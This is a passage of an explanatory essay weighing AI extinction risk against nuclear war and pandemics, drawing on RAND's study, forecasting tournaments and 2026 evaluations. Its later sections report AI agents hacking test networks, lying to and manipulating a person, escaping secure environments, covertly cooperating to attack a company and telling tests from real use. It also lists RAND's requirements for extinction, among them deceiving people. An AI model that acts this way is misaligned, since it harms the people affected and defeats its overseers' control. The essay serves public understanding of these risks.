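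The team was less sure about pathogens. A pathogen that infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill the people in them. The team wrote of this scenario that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

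**Climate-altering gases.** The team thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can already make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but could not say what AI would add to it. Hiding a chemical programme of that size seems extremely difficult.

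In all three cases, the team concluded, extinction would have to be deliberate, and the AI would need four things:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing.
4. The ability to keep running without human maintainers.

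Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He concludes that killing everyone would be very hard, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. He would spend money on AI safety, partly because it also reduces smaller harms, but would not halt development.

RAND's test was meant for AI, but it is more revealing when applied to nuclear war. The team's own findings about today's arsenal imply that no one could describe a scenario in which nuclear war is conclusively an extinction threat. Critics most often cite nuclear war as the proven extinction risk, yet the study found it the least able to cause extinction. The fourth item on the list also suggests a way in which AI might be worse than a human mass murderer. People who released an extinction-level plague would probably die of it, or at least be unable to hunt down the survivors, whereas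 an AI that could run its own power stations might carry on.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. On this view, an AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked. This is a good objection to RAND's treatment of isolated survivors and secrecy, since both matter much less once nobody can resist. However, the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the article doesn't explain how an AI would gain equivalent power, beyond suggesting that it could manipulate the media and hire people with stolen money. A commenter reasonably asked for a concrete example.

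### AI can work through the other two

RAND's scenarios make the three risks hard to rank because they can overlap. If a rogue AI designed a virus that killed 2 billion people, the event would be both an AI disaster and a pandemic. Ranking AI against pandemics therefore partly compares a cause with its effect.

AI might also make nuclear war more likely without going rogue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how better intelligence analysis could reveal the positions of missiles and nuclear submarines. A country that knew where its rival's weapons were could hope to destroy them in a first strike, and the rival, knowing this, might feel pressure to act sooner. Autonomous weapons could add to the danger by attacking command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) contrasts nuclear weapons, which relatively few actors control,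 with AI, which spreads quickly among states, companies and others, and affects many kinds of risk at once.

This overlap weakens the objection that AI extinction has no mechanism, because an AI could use mechanisms that biologists and physicists already understand. It does not show that an AI would have the motive or the ability to take control, which Andrew Ng and other sceptics doubt. The overlap also gives Vermeer a practical answer to the problem of priorities, since cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the worst greenhouse gases and watching for new diseases would all make extinction harder, whether or not an AI was trying to cause it.

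### What forecasters made of the three risks

The most direct numerical comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 80 were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk generally. Because nobody would be alive to collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts and for arguing persuasively.

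The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so neither the 1918 influenza nor COVID-19 would count. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives median estimates of the probability of each by 2100, with experts estimating the risk from the hazard in their own field.

| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
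|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | – | 0.012% | 1.01% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts gives a rough estimate of how often they expected each kind of catastrophe to end in extinction: about one in six for AI, one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in 150 for pathogens. The experts considered AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, and also more likely to cause extinction.

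The ranking also depended on the time period. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report that for the period up to 2030, superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear weapons was ten times as likely as extinction from AI (0.001% against 0.0001%). For the period up to 2050, they thought extinction from AI was more likely. So a superforecaster in 2022 could have said, without contradiction, that nuclear war was the more urgent danger and that AI was more likely to cause extinction over the century.

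A planner who goes by expected deaths can combine the two thresholds. Suppose that every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 10% of 8 billion people, the lowest toll that counts as a catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians then give about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100, 37 million from nuclear weapons and 15 million from pathogens. AI's lead depends on that assumption, since the nuclear figure would rise to 69 million if a nuclear catastrophe killed 20% instead. Still, it would be strange to accept these numbers and leave AI off a list that included the other two.

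The participants seem to have agreed. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was when superforecasters divided $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of these risks. In the survey after the tournament, they gave nuclear risk the most and AI the second most.

There are good reasons not to rely on the experts' column. The extinction figure for pathogens comes from only seven biology experts, who answered in a separate survey because the organisers feared that an open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. Bridget Williams, who wrote up those results with the institute, says that every group ranked pathogens as the least likely of the three to cause extinction. That does not fit the nuclear experts' median of 0.55%, so it is unclear which risk experts ranked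 second and which third. The experts were also an unusual sample. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the report as saying that 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the first results, from the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by then. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four tests, and experts had given it 24.6%. An AI system also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

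The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so it doesn't follow that the experts were right about extinction as well. After the tournament, superforecasters also estimated the risk on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Anyone who held those views in 2022 and has since come to expect such an AI within decades should have moved at least some way towards the higher figure.

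### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should ignore such numbers. In a 2024 essay, they note that insurers can estimate a probability by counting past accidents, and astronomers can work out from physics whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. AI extinction has no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from, which leaves personal judgment, and they regard the resulting estimates as little more than feelings in numerical form. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars does not help much, because it cannot show skill at predicting very rare events. They also argue that a government that wants to restrict people's freedom should give them reasons they can examine, and that a guess is not such a reason. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says that no scientific method can determine the odds, and adds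 that people who quote a probability of "doom" don't all mean extinction.

The tournament gives this argument some support. When the organisers surveyed the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower if asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test them for it.

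Forecasters have past cases of pandemics that killed at least 1% of humanity. According to Williams, most teams put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. The teams then argued about which centuries to count and how much modern medicine had changed the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of forecasting. But the record contains no pandemic that killed everyone, and extending the trend from 1% to 100% requires the sort of judgment they object to. For nuclear extinction, researchers can use physics and crop science to predict much of what a given amount of soot would do, but these fields help much less in predicting whether the last billion people would survive or whether the war would happen at all.

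So the argument does apply to extinction from nuclear war and pandemics. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of about eight for AI, seven for nuclear weapons and 84 for pathogens, though the last figure could easily be a fluke because there were only seven biology experts. Estimates for AI from outside the tournament vary much more widely. The ones the institute lists for comparison differ by a factor of 20,000, from 0.0005% to the 10% that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice*, though Ord also counted disasters that leave survivors with no future worth having. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the risk much higher, writing that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone dies.

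Governments, however, can justify vaccines by the risk of another 1918 flu pandemic, and arms control by the risk of losing a few cities, without estimating the chance of extinction. Hardly any of that work would stop if someone proved that neither hazard could kill everyone. The signatories asked for action on AI specifically because of extinction, so doubts about the extinction estimate weaken their case more than they weaken the case for vaccines or arms control.

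## Was AI extinction less urgent than dangers already present, and is it now?

Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still think that governments had more pressing things to do in 2023. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued this in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) on the day CAIS published its statement. Narayanan also rejects numerical estimates of extinction risk.

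### The case for dealing with other things first

Lazar and his co-authors argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. The COVID-19 pandemic was still going on, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war "an imminent threat", and climate change, which the CAIS statement did not mention, had very likely begun. They accepted that recent progress had perhaps made human extinction from a future AI more likely, but doubted that this risk was equally pressing.

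They then asked whether the signatories believed that existing AI systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the executives who signed should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If not, extinction would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate, and the harms AI was already doing should come first. They thought most signatories held the second view. Narayanan had earlier told the BBC that "current AI is nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise."

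The demand that executives shut down their companies is hasty, because a company that closed on its own would leave AI development to its rivals, some of them probably less careful. An executive could therefore fear extinction and still reasonably keep going. But that executive should at least be calling for a halt that binds everyone, and the CAIS statement contained no such call.

Urgency also depends on how long preparation takes. If a dangerous AI is 20 years away and learning to control it will take 20 years, the work is urgent now. Lazar and colleagues offered a partial answer: build institutions that reduce today's risks and can take on new ones as people learn more about them. They also asked why anyone would trust a society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling the AI it has.

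Their other argument was that a "rogue human" using AI could do whatever a rogue AI could do, and would probably do it much sooner. This is a good reason to put misuse ahead of runaway AI, but a weak reason to put AI behind pandemics and nuclear war, because it implies that serious harm from AI could come sooner than the people worried about rogue AI expect. The CAIS statement also didn't specify a rogue AI. The BBC reported that the disaster scenarios on CAIS's website included the use of drug-discovery tools to build chemical weapons.

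### Did talk of extinction crowd out everything else?

Narayanan also told the BBC that disaster scenarios had distracted attention from the near-term harms of AI. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS replied to this kind of criticism that societies can manage several risks at once, "yes/and" and not "either/or". He told the BBC that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically" because work on today's problems can help with later ones, and his critics more or less agree that it can.

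The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is a factual one, but few of those who made it offered evidence. In the version of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed from press articles, talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians from today's harms to future AI. Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced that talk of extinction causes these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT would explain both the increased funding and the fear of extinction.

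In the months after the CAIS statement, the risk of extinction doesn't seem to have driven out governments' and donors' other concerns about AI. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four sessions about risk covered subjects related to extinction. These few cases can't settle the question, and nobody knows what would have happened without the statement.

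### Control over physical systems

The argument that AI extinction was less urgent than present dangers rested mostly on how far AI was from being dangerous, and AI has changed a great deal since. We can gauge how much by checking it against the RAND team's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of causing it, control over physical systems that could cause it, the ability to deceive people, and the ability to keep running without them.

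Hacking is one way to get control of machinery, and AI systems have become much better at it. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, builds simulated company networks for AI models to attack. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to take over, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts.

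The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

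The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Anyone using the public version against a real company would have to get past the safeguards, and probably some defenders too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

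Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "Elite". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached a "Critical" level of ability. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

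Hacking a company network is still far from hacking a missile or a chemical plant. The closest test to what RAND described is Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Hijacking industrial controls could kill people, but RAND's gas scenario would require far more.

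Pathogens would need far less industry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker than having evidence that a novice would succeed. The finding also concerns human attackers, so it supports the warning about rogue humans more than the one about rogue AI.

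### Deceiving people

The evidence on deception includes real events. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident that the institute had reported in August. Staff had given AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, internet access for a hacking test. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls, and resumed most of its work around the start of October.

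Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, mentioned what sounds like the same incident in a lecture. In Field's (2026) account of it in *‘Sock puppets’*, a Claude agent lied to a person who stood in the way of its task and tried to manipulate them into going along.

The institute said that several organisations had experienced broadly similar incidents. *AISN #79*, the CAIS newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after cooperating covertly.

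That casts doubt on Andrew Ng's estimate, which assumed a less than 1 in 100 chance that other leading AI systems would fail to raise the alarm about a rogue one or stop it. The OpenAI agents came from a single company, so their behavior isn't direct evidence of how rival systems would behave. But it shows that an AI may help another AI to misbehave, so Ng's assumption now looks optimistic.

Tests may also miss some of this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could overlook dangerous abilities.

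### Motive and self-sufficiency

The evidence for the other two items on RAND's list is much thinner. In the incident Christiano described, the agent was trying to complete a challenge people had set it, and nothing suggests that it was aiming to kill anyone. Its behaviour resembles Bengio's second scenario, in which an AI does harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, though the harm was far smaller. The agent did gain a little power by breaking into accounts it had no right to use, but it did so for a goal people had given it. The incident is therefore not the kind of case that Rose Hadshar looked for in 2023 and could not find.

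Of the things an AI would need to cause human extinction, a murderous objective may be the easiest for a human to supply. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted some threats on Twitter. Nobody was in danger, because the agent had no means of achieving its objective. The same instruction would be more worrying if someone gave it to a model that could break into well-defended networks, which is one reason the safeguards on public models matter.

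To outlive humanity, an AI would also have to keep itself running. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of "simplified self-replication", meaning an AI's ability to copy itself from one computer to others. This would make an AI harder to switch off, but it wouldn't keep power stations running, and the copies would stop without electricity. No country is close to having the fully automated economy that Blake Richards and his co-authors thought an AI would need, so their objection is about as strong now as it was in 2023. The objection doesn't rule out an AI keeping some people alive for as long as it needs them.

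### How the 2023 argument has aged

Narayanan's remark that AI was "nowhere near capable enough" was probably right about the AI of 2023. In December 2026, a critic could still fairly say it about running an economy without people, but not about hacking or deception.

Lazar and his co-authors also assumed that runaway AI would take a significant scientific advance that nobody could foresee. The abilities that have arrived so far don't seem to have needed one. Bengio and colleagues attribute the recent gains to larger models, better techniques for refining a model after its initial training, and more computing power for working through each answer. Developers were already working on all three in 2023. The remaining steps may need a breakthrough, but the critics can no longer assume so.

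Their prediction about rogue humans has held up better. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November survey of the evidence, lists many incidents of criminal misuse and strong evidence of AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks. For catastrophic and existential risks, it lists "limited real-world exposure" and evidence mainly from capability tests and expert judgment. An AI breaking into a network is not a precedent for human extinction, and the critics could fairly point out that the situation is still the one they described in 2023.

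They expected rogue humans at "a much earlier stage" than rogue AI, but they may have been wrong about the gap in time. By the summer of 2026, companies and governments were dealing with both criminals who used AI and AI agents that exceeded their instructions, though the agents had done far less damage.

### Christiano's coin flip

Some people who worry about AI extinction now give much shorter timescales. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. Hinton had invited Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, to speak.

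In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Together, these estimates imply a risk of roughly 25% in each of the following two years, if the risk is spread evenly between them.

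Christiano was talking about takeover, not extinction. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, and said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Wells's subheading turned this into "AI will probably kill most of us", but the most likely of many causes can still be less than 50% likely. Reporters similarly exaggerated the CAIS statement in 2023.

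His position answers the question that Lazar and his co-authors put to the signatories, and it avoids the inconsistency they alleged. He thinks the immediate successors of today's systems might be disastrous, and he wants companies to stop part of their work. Constantin quotes him as saying of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". His numbers are open to Narayanan's complaint about such estimates, but anyone who believes even the 10% has no reason to regard the danger as less urgent than a pandemic or a nuclear war.

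Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has not changed his mind. In 2023 he said that AI researchers usually reacted to "these prophecies of doom" by facepalming. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports that in May he told Axios there was "nothing qualitatively different" between earlier technological revolutions and this one. LeCun was mostly talking about jobs, but he added that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. Their distress is a real harm if the warnings are false, but it is not evidence about whether they are false.

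Some of the disagreement has narrowed. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers, and Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's frequent co-author, was in the writing group, though none of them necessarily agrees with everything in it. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This is roughly the old argument about urgency, without the question of distraction.

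### Eighty-five seconds to midnight

In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which already counted AI among its "apocalyptic dangers", still gave nuclear war and pandemics a kind of precedence. That month its experts moved the Doomsday Clock, their symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) discusses AI under the heading of disruptive technologies. The experts worry that people will use AI to design new pathogens, and that armed forces will rely on it too heavily in decisions about nuclear weapons.

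They also expect AI to spread so much false information that societies will struggle to deal with "urgent major threats like nuclear war, pandemics, and climate change". So they call only the older dangers "urgent" and treat AI mainly as something that makes them worse. Their discussion of AI doesn't mention that it might escape human control. They wrote it six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
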